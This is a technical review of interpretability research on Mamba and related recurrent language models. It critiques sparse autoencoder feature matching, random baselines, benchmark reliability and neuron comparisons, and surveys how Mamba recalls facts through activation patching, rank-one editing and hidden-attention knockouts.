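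$$J(m,q) = \frac{|T_m\cap T_q|}{|T_m\cup T_q|}$$

If two features each fire on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, the union has 150 tokens and J is 50/150, or 1/3. The study paired each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that gave the highest J.

These best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues called a feature "aligned" if it scored above 0.35, "grey matter" if it scored from 0.28 to 0.35, and "alien" if it scored below 0.25. That gave 12,285 aligned features, two grey and one alien. They acknowledge that they derived the thresholds from these same scores, so the 99.98% alignment rate mostly reflects the shape of the distribution, in which nearly all the scores lie in roughly the top third of a narrow range. Even the highest score is modest, since if two equally common features have J = 0.41, each fires on only 58% of the tokens where the other does.

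The paper doesn't work out how high J would be by chance, but the calculation is short. If two features fire independently, each on a share p of all tokens, both fire on p² of them and at least one fires on 2p − p². Therefore

$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Searching for the best match among 32,768 features raises the chance level further. If the Pythia dictionary contains a feature that fires on every token, its J with any Mamba feature is p, the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires.

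| Share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires | Chance J with an equally common partner | J with a partner that is always active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.212 | 0.35 |
| 0.52 | 0.351 | 0.52 |

Chance alone would put features above the 0.35 threshold if they fired on about 52% of tokens. If one Pythia feature were always active, firing on just over 35% would be enough. For features that fire on 1% of tokens, a score of 0.35 would be 70 times the chance level and strong evidence of a real match. The firing rates would show which case applies, but Nagaraj and colleagues do not report them.

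The scores themselves give some grounds for suspicion. The two models share a tokenizer, and many SAE features respond to a single token. Two features for the same token should fire in almost exactly the same places and have a J close to 1, much as more than a quarter of the features in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a correlation above 0.95. Yet none of the 12,288 Mamba features scored above 0.412. Features that fire on a large share of tokens would explain this, and counting every activation above zero makes such features more likely, because faint background activity counts as much as a strong response. (A badly trained Mamba SAE is another possibility.)

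A simple control would be to shift one model's activations by a few thousand tokens and repeat the search. The shift preserves every feature's firing rate but destroys any match in content. If most scores still stayed above 0.35, the alignment would be an artefact.

### The "junk drawer" feature

Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the three features outside the aligned category. The one they discuss most, number 4454, responds to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in the middle of a Spanish film title. Its best match in Pythia responds to line breaks after the time "5:00" in tables. They call the Mamba feature a "junk drawer" and suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine formatting details that Pythia can keep separate with attention.

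A simpler explanation is dictionary size. The Mamba dictionary has 16 entries per residual coordinate and the Pythia dictionary has 64, and a smaller dictionary has to merge more concepts into each entry. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the case as a hypothesis. Their SAE also reads the residual stream, so it doesn't directly measure the recurrent state, whose limited capacity is the proposed cause. Training a Mamba SAE with 49,152 entries, which is also 64 per coordinate, would show whether feature 4454 splits into several cleaner features.

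The other two features respond most strongly to "External links" headings and to separators in web addresses. The paper interprets them as landmarks that help Mamba reset its state, but it reports no intervention to test this. Their low scores are hard to read as divergence. If the features are as specific as their strongest examples suggest, they fire rarely, and their scores of 0.34 and 0.23 are far above chance. If they instead fire often, the strongest examples cover only a small part of what they respond to.

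### How well do random models and random dictionaries score?

Chance baselines are just as important for the claim that dictionary features are easy to interpret. Researchers usually measure this with automated interpretation. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes the feature, and a model then uses that description to predict where the feature is active in new texts.

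In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped. The scores fell to around chance only when they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Much of the score therefore seems to come from the text. Any given word is absent most of the time, and random layers preserve enough of that sparsity for an SAE to find features that respond to particular words.

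The result is weaker for small models. In Pythia-70M, features from random weights scored clearly lower than features from trained ones, and the Mamba models compared so far are also fairly small, at about 130 million parameters. The random baseline still matters for the cross-architecture matches, because most of the near-perfect pairs that Wang and colleagues found were simple features for single tokens or word endings, which random networks can also produce. Matching features between an untrained Mamba and an untrained Pythia would show how much of the 0.68 depends on training.

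Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a transformer, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. One version kept the dictionary directions fixed at random values and trained only the encoder, which decides when each feature fires. Another instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so the firing patterns were random apart from a learned threshold. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

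| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 as the chance level. The editing test swaps feature values between inputs, for example to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

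The soft-frozen result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a vector made of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts of any chosen direction at right angles to it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the chosen direction is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. However, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with the chosen direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

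The encoder matters even more for interpretability, because automated interpretation scores a feature by when it fires, which the encoder controls. Both versions with constrained directions had fully trained encoders. The version with a random encoder is the stricter control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Full training also produced a statistically significant advantage in most comparisons across models and layers: all 30 for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The tests show that a good score is weak evidence of a good dictionary, but they do not show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

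A separate experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it used artificial data whose true directions were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the features that produced the data.

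### Can the benchmarks tell good SAEs from bad ones?

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked SAEBench's main quality measures by rerunning them on the same SAE with new random seeds, tracking them through training, and comparing them with the ground truth on artificial data.

Two measures failed badly, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. The first, spurious correlation removal, tests whether deleting a few features removes an irrelevant cue, such as gender, from a classifier. When it deletes 500 features, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, and on artificial data better SAEs tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). Even with the standard ten deletions, a perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. The second, a related measure called targeted probe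 perturbation, had essentially no correlation with the ground truth at its standard setting.

Probing held up better, and a version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the audit. But small differences are hard to detect. Chanin estimated that two single runs on Gemma-2-2B must differ by more than 0.035 on the standard one-feature probing test, or 0.016 on automated interpretation, for the difference to be detectable. The probing gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their random directions was 0.03, close to the 0.035 threshold. Although they averaged over three seeds, the test may still be too noisy to reveal a real advantage. When Chanin compared four close variants of one SAE design, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

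### Neurons as the baseline

Random baselines show how much of a score is easy to get, but to judge whether dictionaries improve on the network's own units, we have to score those units with the same tests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) does this for the hidden neurons of transformer MLPs. An MLP adds up one output direction per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, and an SAE's decoder has the same form. A neuron's input weights are the "key" that determines when it fires, and its output direction is the "value" it contributes.

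| Units in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B | Automated interpretation | Probing accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| All MLP neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Setting all but the ten largest neuron activations to zero nearly closes the gap in automated interpretation scores, which suggests that the SAE's lead on this measure comes largely from sparsity. However, those ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. Sparsity during training had an even larger effect in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where neurons in a model trained to keep only its largest activations scored 0.87, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary model of equal width.

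Neurons are "nearly as interpretable" as SAE features on the raw scores, but SAE features have a clearer lead when both are compared with a random baseline. In Gemma, ordinary neurons beat neurons with random weights by only 0.03, while SAE features beat them by 0.10. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger transformer, the margins were about 0.10 and 0.16. The SAE's largest relative lead was in spurious correlation removal, the measure that Chanin found unreliable. One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin and could not interpret most of either (36 neurons and 35 SAE features), though this result rests on one person's judgement.

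Neurons have done better in causal tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama-3.1-8B that could make a verb agree with its subject while every other unit of the same kind stayed at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which matched the SAEs trained on the same MLPs. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output coordinates instead of its hidden neurons, which alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. Comparing SAE features with single units at a poorly chosen site can therefore produce a large advantage that has little to do with the dictionary.

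*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside transformers, likewise found SAE features no better than the raw coordinates of the same hidden vectors. Directions learned with supervision did best. This favours directions over coordinates, but only when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

### What do defenders of SAEs reply?

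Researchers who work with SAEs have mostly accepted these results but disputed what they imply. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the random-transformer finding was valid but partly due to the automated interpretation procedure. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the related problem that automated interpretation scores mix the quality of the written description with the clarity of the feature itself, so a clear feature with a poor description would score badly.

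Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that was missing from the average score. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, while features from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Korznikov and colleagues also present their work as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs.

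The strongest defence of dictionaries is that they help researchers discover concepts. A probe or a supervised direction needs a concept to start from, while an SAE produces candidate features that nobody had thought to label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, but insist that a useful feature need not be one the model uses. Neurons need no labels either, so this argument favours SAEs over probes more than over single units. To favour SAEs over single units on the same grounds, researchers would have to show that a dictionary reveals concepts that no neuron or channel isolates.

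### What would a fair test in a recurrent model hold equal?

All of these tests used transformers, and nobody appears to have published a replication on Mamba or RWKV. RWKV would be the easier place to start because channel mixing in RWKV-7 is a plain two-layer MLP, so Ye and colleagues' comparison would apply almost unchanged. The MLP's squared ReLU also already sets many activations to exactly zero.

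Mamba has no MLP, but its output matrix offers a close substitute. Write $g_{t,e}$ for the value of inner channel e after the gate and $\omega_e$ for the matching column of $W_o$. The block's output is then a sum with one direction per channel:

$$o_t = \sum_e g_{t,e}\,\omega_e, \qquad g_{t,e} = y_{t,e}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(z_{t,e})$$

Both the channels and the SAE features should come from this vector g. Taking the SAE features from the residual stream instead would repeat the mismatch in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and Arora and colleagues' result shows that the choice of site can have a large effect.

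The number of units also has to match, as in the comparison between models. Mamba-130M has 1,536 inner channels per layer, while an SAE with 32 entries per channel would have 49,152. Sampling 1,536 entries at random would equalise the numbers, as would training another SAE with only 1,536 entries.

Sparsity is harder to equalise. Inner channels are almost never exactly zero and can be negative, so the comparison could keep the k channels with the largest absolute values on each token and use a Top-k SAE with the same k. But the Gemma results suggest that the channels would then explain much less of the variance. Matching the variance instead would require more active channels than SAE features. The study would therefore have to report scores over a range of k, along with the variance explained at each.

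The same language model should write and score the explanations for every unit, without being told where the unit came from. The test texts should include the token that activates a unit in contexts where the unit is silent, or features for single words will pass too easily. Excerpts for Mamba should also be longer than those often used in transformer studies, because a slowly decaying channel may respond to something hundreds of tokens earlier and would look meaningless in a short excerpt. The baselines would be randomly rotated channels, an SAE with a random encoder and a Mamba with random weights, with several seeds for each.

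Causal effect requires an intervention that treats both kinds of unit alike. Replacing g with the SAE's reconstruction would not, because it also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to add only the change in the chosen features:

$$g' = g + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

A single channel fits the same formula, with $d_i$ pointing along that channel's axis. The channel and feature edits should have equal length and be compared with a control edit of that length in a random direction. The measurements should cover unrelated behaviour as well as the intended effect, since a large enough edit in any direction will change the output.

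Editing after the gate has another advantage. On a fixed text, changing g at one token cannot alter the same layer's recurrent state, because the layer has already updated it. The change can still alter the states of every later layer and so affect predictions many tokens later. An edit before the recurrence would also disturb the memory of the layer's other channels.

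## Where in Mamba are facts recalled?

When Mamba-2.8b completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", the answer has to come from the model's weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Sen Sharma and colleagues intervened in the model as it ran and found that activations matter most for this kind of recall at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt ("played") in the late layers. Endy and colleagues cut connections between tokens and found that information from the subject reaches the end of the prompt about 70% of the way through the network. Both studies narrow recall to layers, token positions and weight matrices, but not to single channels, because every intervention they used acts on thousands of channels at once.

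### Activation patching

Studies of recall usually represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "professionally played" and "basketball". Activation patching compares three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt about Jordan's sport, and the experimenter saves all the activations. In the corrupted run, Pelé's name replaces Jordan's in the prompt, and the model outputs "soccer". The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run and lets the model compute the rest as usual. If "basketball" becomes likely again, that activation carries information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé.

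The indirect effect measures how much of the lost probability returns. With p standing for the probability of the clean answer, "basketball", in each run,

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6.

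Earlier work on transformers corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, which can push the model into states that no real text produces. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the peak in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was much weaker when they swapped the subject for another than when they added noise. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects, so their Mamba results don't depend on the method that exaggerates peaks.

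They averaged the indirect effect over 400 facts of six kinds, including the capitals of countries, the headquarters of companies and the sports of athletes. Restoring the residual stream had a large effect at the two sites described above. The late site is unsurprising. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so restoring that token near the final layer restores nearly everything that determines the answer. The early site is more informative because it shows that the model has gathered much of the information it needs about Jordan by the end of his name, before it processes the relation. Earlier studies had found the same two sites in GPT models.

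### What do the recurrence and the gate contribute?

Sen Sharma and colleagues also patched the output of the recurrence ($y_t$), the gate ($\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$) and the block's output after $W_o$ separately, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time. The block's output had strong effects at both sites, while the output of the recurrence mattered only at the late site, much like the output of attention in a transformer. The gate's effects were weak throughout, though somewhat stronger at the early site than at the late one. No part of the Mamba block specialises in the early site as the MLPs do in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

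A second experiment blocked individual paths. The researchers again restored the residual stream at one token and one layer, but held the recurrence, the gate or the whole block output at that token to its values from the corrupted run. If the restored information normally acts through the blocked part, the indirect effect should fall. At the subject's last token, before about layer 27 of 64, blocking any of the three reduced the effect considerably. Blocking the whole output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the recurrence.

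In the same experiment, restoring the residual stream at layers up to about layer 46 had a strong effect at the subject's last token and a negligible one at the end of the prompt. At later layers, the effect at the subject's last token disappeared and the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to 1.0. In layers 47 to 50, blocking the recurrence or the whole output at the last token still reduced the effect. Mamba therefore seems to move information about the subject to the end of the prompt around this depth, and the transition is sharper than in Pythia.

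Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that $W_o$ plays the largest role at both sites. As further evidence, they subtracted the separate effects of the recurrence and the gate from the effect of the block's output, and a clear effect remained at the early site. But $W_o$ has the same weights in all three runs, so patching the product $y_t\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$ would give the same result as patching the output. The remainder must therefore come from how the recurrence and the gate combine. Suppose that in one channel both factors equal 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring either alone raises the product from 1 to 2, while restoring both raises it to 4. The joint gain of 3 exceeds the sum of the separate gains before $W_o$ is applied. At the early site, the subject's attributes may therefore depend on the two paths jointly, channel by channel.

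### Editing a fact with a rank-one change

If a matrix helps to recall a fact, changing it might change the fact. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is a method from transformer research that treats a weight matrix W as a memory in which an input vector, the key, retrieves an output vector, the value. To make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England, ROME takes the input to W at the subject's last token as the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "England", while penalising changes to unrelated answers. Finally it adds a matrix Δ that maps the key to the new value:

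$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top}{u\cdot k_*}, \qquad (W+\Delta)\,k = Wk + \frac{u\cdot k}{u\cdot k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Setting k equal to $k_*$ in the second formula gives $v_*$, as intended. For any other input, the size of the change depends on the input's component along u, a direction ROME chooses to disturb other keys as little as possible. The edit has rank one because it depends only on that component and always changes the output along a single direction, $v_* - Wk_*$.

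Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this on three matrices in every layer of Mamba-2.8b, using the first 2,000 cases of CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false replacements. They scored each edit on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether it stayed more likely when they rephrased the prompt, and whether similar subjects kept their correct answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which falls sharply if any of them is low. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give an overall score of 0.43.

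| Matrix | What it feeds | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | Convolution and recurrence | High scores in early to middle layers, but poor transfer to rephrased prompts in the earliest ones |
| $W_g$ | Gate | High scores in early to middle layers, with sudden drops at some middle layers and a decline after about layer 43 |
| $W_o$ | Residual stream | Best overall scores and transfer to rephrased prompts, with a decline after about layer 43 |

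The decline after layer 43 fits the patching results, since by then the subject's last token has nearly stopped influencing the answer. Otherwise the edits provide little evidence about where the model stores a fact, because edits to three different matrices worked over a wide range of layers, and they cannot all have changed the one place where the fact was stored. Studies of transformers had already found that the sites with the strongest patching effects are not always the best sites for editing.

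There is also evidence that an intervention along one direction can change which fact a model recalls without acting on its usual recall mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) reports that patching a single direction in a transformer's MLP activations could replace the recalled object even where patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. The successful direction activated a dormant circuit. A rank-one edit also works through one optimised direction, so its success is compatible with the same explanation.

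### Can a linear map read the answer from the subject?

Patching and editing show where recall can be disrupted but not how the model gets from a subject to an answer. In a transformer, the early layers seem to enrich the subject's representation with many attributes, and later attention layers extract the one that the prompt asks for. Earlier work on transformers had found that a single linear map can imitate the extraction step for some relations. With x for the residual stream at the subject's last token and F(x) for the representation from which the model predicts the answer,

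$$F(x) \approx \beta J x + b$$

J is a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the subject's representation change the output. Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged J and b over five example subjects for each relation, and searched for the best layer, scale β and rank for J. They measured faithfulness, the share of facts for which the linear map gives the correct answer.

Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia-2.8b. It was poor in both models when a relation had many possible answers. This suggests that a fixed matrix can read the answer from Mamba's representation for some relations, but most need something more complicated. Where the matrix works, it combines all 2,560 residual coordinates. This supports an explanation in terms of directions, but it doesn't show that any single coordinate carries the answer.

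### Blocking what a token passes on

To trace how information moves between tokens, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They did this in windows of ten layers, which stops the token from passing its specific content to later tokens through those layers. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer on 700 facts.

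Blocking the subject lowered the probability most in two ranges of layers. The first was at the start of the network, where the model has to combine a name's tokens, such as the pieces of "Eiffel" and the word "Tower". The second was at layers 43 to 48, close to the change that path blocking had revealed. Blocking only the subject's last token had the largest effect around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the model has normally recognised the subject by then. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in early and middle layers.

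This method cannot show which later token used the information. Silencing "Jordan" cuts off every later token's access to it, so the answer may get worse because a token in the middle of the prompt lost that information. In a transformer, researchers can cut a single connection by preventing one token from attending to another. Doing the same in Mamba requires an equivalent of the attention weight.

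### Hidden attention

Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf had shown in 2024 how to find one. Because the recurrence is linear once the step sizes and the vectors B and C are set, it can be unrolled into a sum over all earlier tokens. In the notation used above for Mamba-1, inner channel e has the output

$$y_{t,e} = \sum_{j\le t} M^{(e)}_{t,j}\,c_{j,e} + s_e\,c_{t,e}$$

$$M^{(e)}_{t,j} = \sum_n C_{t,n}\,\exp\Big(A_{e,n}\sum_{k=j+1}^{t}\Delta_{k,e}\Big)\,\Delta_{j,e}\,B_{j,n}$$

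Read from right to left, the second formula describes how strongly token j writes to slot n, how much of that content survives the decay between j and t, and how strongly token t reads what remains. The number $M^{(e)}_{t,j}$ acts as an attention weight from token t to token j. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these numbers can be negative and do not sum to one. There are also far more of them, since each layer of Mamba-2.8b has 5,120 such matrices, one per inner channel. A Mamba-2 layer has one per head.

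Endy and colleagues cut the connection between two tokens by setting the corresponding entry to zero in every channel of nine consecutive layers. They tested models including Mamba-1, Mamba-2, GPT-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 design, on 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". In each experiment, they cut the last token's access to one part of the prompt.

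| Source cut off from the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop about 70% of the way through | Same | Same |
| Relation | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Strong drop in very early layers |
| Last token itself | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little reliance | Little reliance |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Marked drop |

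The subject result is the most consistent. It held across model sizes and in three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. It also matches the depth found in the earlier study of Mamba-2.8b, which used a different intervention and placed the transfer from the subject at layers 43 to 48, between 67% and 75% of the way through the model.

The two studies seem to disagree about which layers use the relation. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking it mattered in early and middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found an effect only in later layers. Their different methods may explain this. Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked a token's output, which also stops information from passing between the relation's words, something that probably happens early. Endy and colleagues removed only the direct connection to the last token.

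The weak effect of the first token is harder to reconcile with a later study of Falcon-Mamba. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed the hidden attention of 200 randomly chosen channels per layer and found that it concentrates increasingly on the first token, which dominates in the last layers. But a token with a large weight may contribute nothing useful to the answer, because the weight multiplies the token's value in that channel, which could be small or nearly the same for every prompt. Comparing the sizes of the products $M^{(e)}_{t,j}c_{j,e}$ would help settle the matter, as would knocking out a single layer at the end of the network.

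### Why does cutting off the last token raise the correct answer's probability?

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues traced the rise to the last layer but did not explain it.

One possible explanation is that the last layer normally reduces the model's confidence in its top prediction, and the knockout may stop this without affecting the fact itself. The correct token was already the top prediction in all 672 cases, so anything that made the model more confident in that prediction would look like better recall. Models exponentiate their output scores to get probabilities, so if the correct token is twice as likely as its nearest rival, tripling all the scores makes it eight times as likely as that rival.

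Running the same knockout on facts the model gets wrong would test this. If the probability of the model's wrong top prediction also rose to nearly 1, the knockout would be changing the model's confidence. If the correct answer became the top prediction instead, the last layer would have been suppressing knowledge the model had already retrieved.

### Can a single connection really be cut?

Sen Sharma and colleagues had considered the same knockout but rejected it because of the short convolution before the recurrence. The convolution reaches back three tokens, so removing the entry for token j leaves copies of its content in the next three positions. When they subtracted only that entry, the model could often still use token j in copying and recall tasks.

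If each word in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, "by" comes three tokens after "Music", so the convolution leaks information about "Music" directly to the last position. This leak doesn't depend on any entry in the hidden attention that connects the two tokens.

Subtracting the leaked copies too would help, but the SiLU function after the convolution prevents an exact separation. If one token contributes 1 to a channel and another contributes −1, they sum to 0, and SiLU(0) = 0. Applying SiLU to each contribution separately gives SiLU(1) = 0.73 and SiLU(−1) = −0.27, which add up to 0.46. There is no unique way to divide the true output between the two tokens.

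*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) measured how much this matters. Its method splits the output approximately by applying SiLU to each token's contribution separately. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the average error per layer was 0.21 in the first third of the network and 0.57 in the last third. Retraining the model without the activation eliminated the error and barely changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard score). On a copying task with known token matches, the approximate method still identified the copied tokens better than hidden attention alone, with an average precision of 0.86 against 0.49 in Mamba-2.

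Endy and colleagues replied that the simple knockout reproduces the pattern known from transformers and gives consistent results in Mamba-2, where the attention interpretation is more direct. But Mamba-2 also has a short convolution, so this agreement does not remove the objection. It does show that an imperfect knockout can remove enough information to reveal a strong dependence. The drop after cutting the subject is therefore fairly good evidence, while the absence of a drop is weaker evidence, since the information may have taken another route.

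The convolution could also lead researchers to credit the wrong token because, as Wang and colleagues found, Mamba often stores a token's information one position late. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) includes this in its minimal circuit for recalling items from a prompt, in which the convolution pairs each token with its predecessor and the recurrence stores the pair. If the same happens with facts, part of the subject's information would enter the state at the next word, and cutting that word would make Mamba appear to rely on the relation. This might explain some of the difference from GPT-2 in the later layers. Researchers could check by cutting the first word after the subject separately from the rest of the relation.

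Even with an exact correction for the convolution, setting a token's entry to zero would remove what the token wrote to a channel but would not undo its erasure of earlier content. A token with a large step size erases much of what the channel already holds. This erasure still affects the entries of earlier tokens, because the formula for $M^{(e)}_{t,j}$ includes the step sizes of all the tokens between j and t.

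Mamba-3 would avoid the leak altogether because it has no short convolution. RWKV-4 is another good candidate. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) rewrites RWKV-4's time mixing as an attention matrix for each channel, with positive weights that sum to one. RWKV-4's token shift reaches back only one token, so a cut would leak less far. Nobody appears to have published such a study of factual recall in RWKV.

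### Is the two-site pattern specific to reading from left to right?

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculated that Mamba and transformers share the two sites because both process text in order. Any model that processes text from left to right can first identify the subject at the end of its name, so it would make sense for the subject's attributes to be retrieved there.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on this. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, not necessarily from left to right. Yet all four models in the study had an early site at the subject's last token, mostly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer's position, mostly in attention. One of them, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen, an ordinary language model, and could have inherited the pattern. Even so, the pattern does not seem to require strict left-to-right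 prediction.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests that a fact may not have a single location within these sites. It searched for the smallest sets of layers that could retrieve a fact. These sets often skipped intermediate layers, and most facts had at least one alternative set. Both Mamba studies intervened on blocks of nine or ten neighbouring layers in most of their experiments, so such a pattern would appear in those results as a single broad peak.

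### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Most of the 2026 follow-ups to the Mamba studies examine how hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, retrieve facts stated in the prompt. Answering a question about a list in the prompt requires the model to find the right entry in its memory of the text, which is a different problem from naming Michael Jordan's sport when the text never mentions it.

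*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) compared retrieval from the prompt with recall of stored facts in Qwen3.5-9B by removing all layers after a chosen one. Retrieval stayed at chance until the kept layers included attention layer 19, then appeared suddenly. Scores on six knowledge benchmarks rose gradually as more layers were kept. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its above-chance retrieval performance but only 47% of its benchmark performance. The benchmarks also test reasoning, so they are only a rough measure of stored facts, but the gradual rise fits the idea that a model accumulates knowledge over many layers.

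In the retrieval task, Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers prepare the query that attention uses to look up the answer. When they copied the output of three recurrent layers at the last token from one prompt to another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar split between recurrent layers and attention on two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, recurrent layers carry "Alice" forward and attention uses it to find "garden". However, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer could also shift the answer, multiplying the odds of the new answer by 1.3 to 2.7 in some models.

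Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory by deleting one of them after the model had read a text. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B could not retrieve a single value from a small dictionary, though they usually still followed an instruction to answer in a particular language. A pure Mamba model has no attention, so its recurrent layers have to do the lookup. The hybrid results therefore need to be tested before they are applied to the late site in Mamba-2.8b. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) uses activation patching on pure Mamba models, but to explain why they fail to retrieve information from the prompt.

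### How many channels does each experiment change?

The experiments on stored facts locate recall much more precisely by layer and token position than by channel. Patching the recurrence's output in ten layers of Mamba-2.8b replaces 51,200 channel values at one token. Cutting a connection in nine layers changes 46,080 entries, one for each inner channel in each layer. A rank-one edit can change all 13 million weights of the matrix, even though it involves a single direction.

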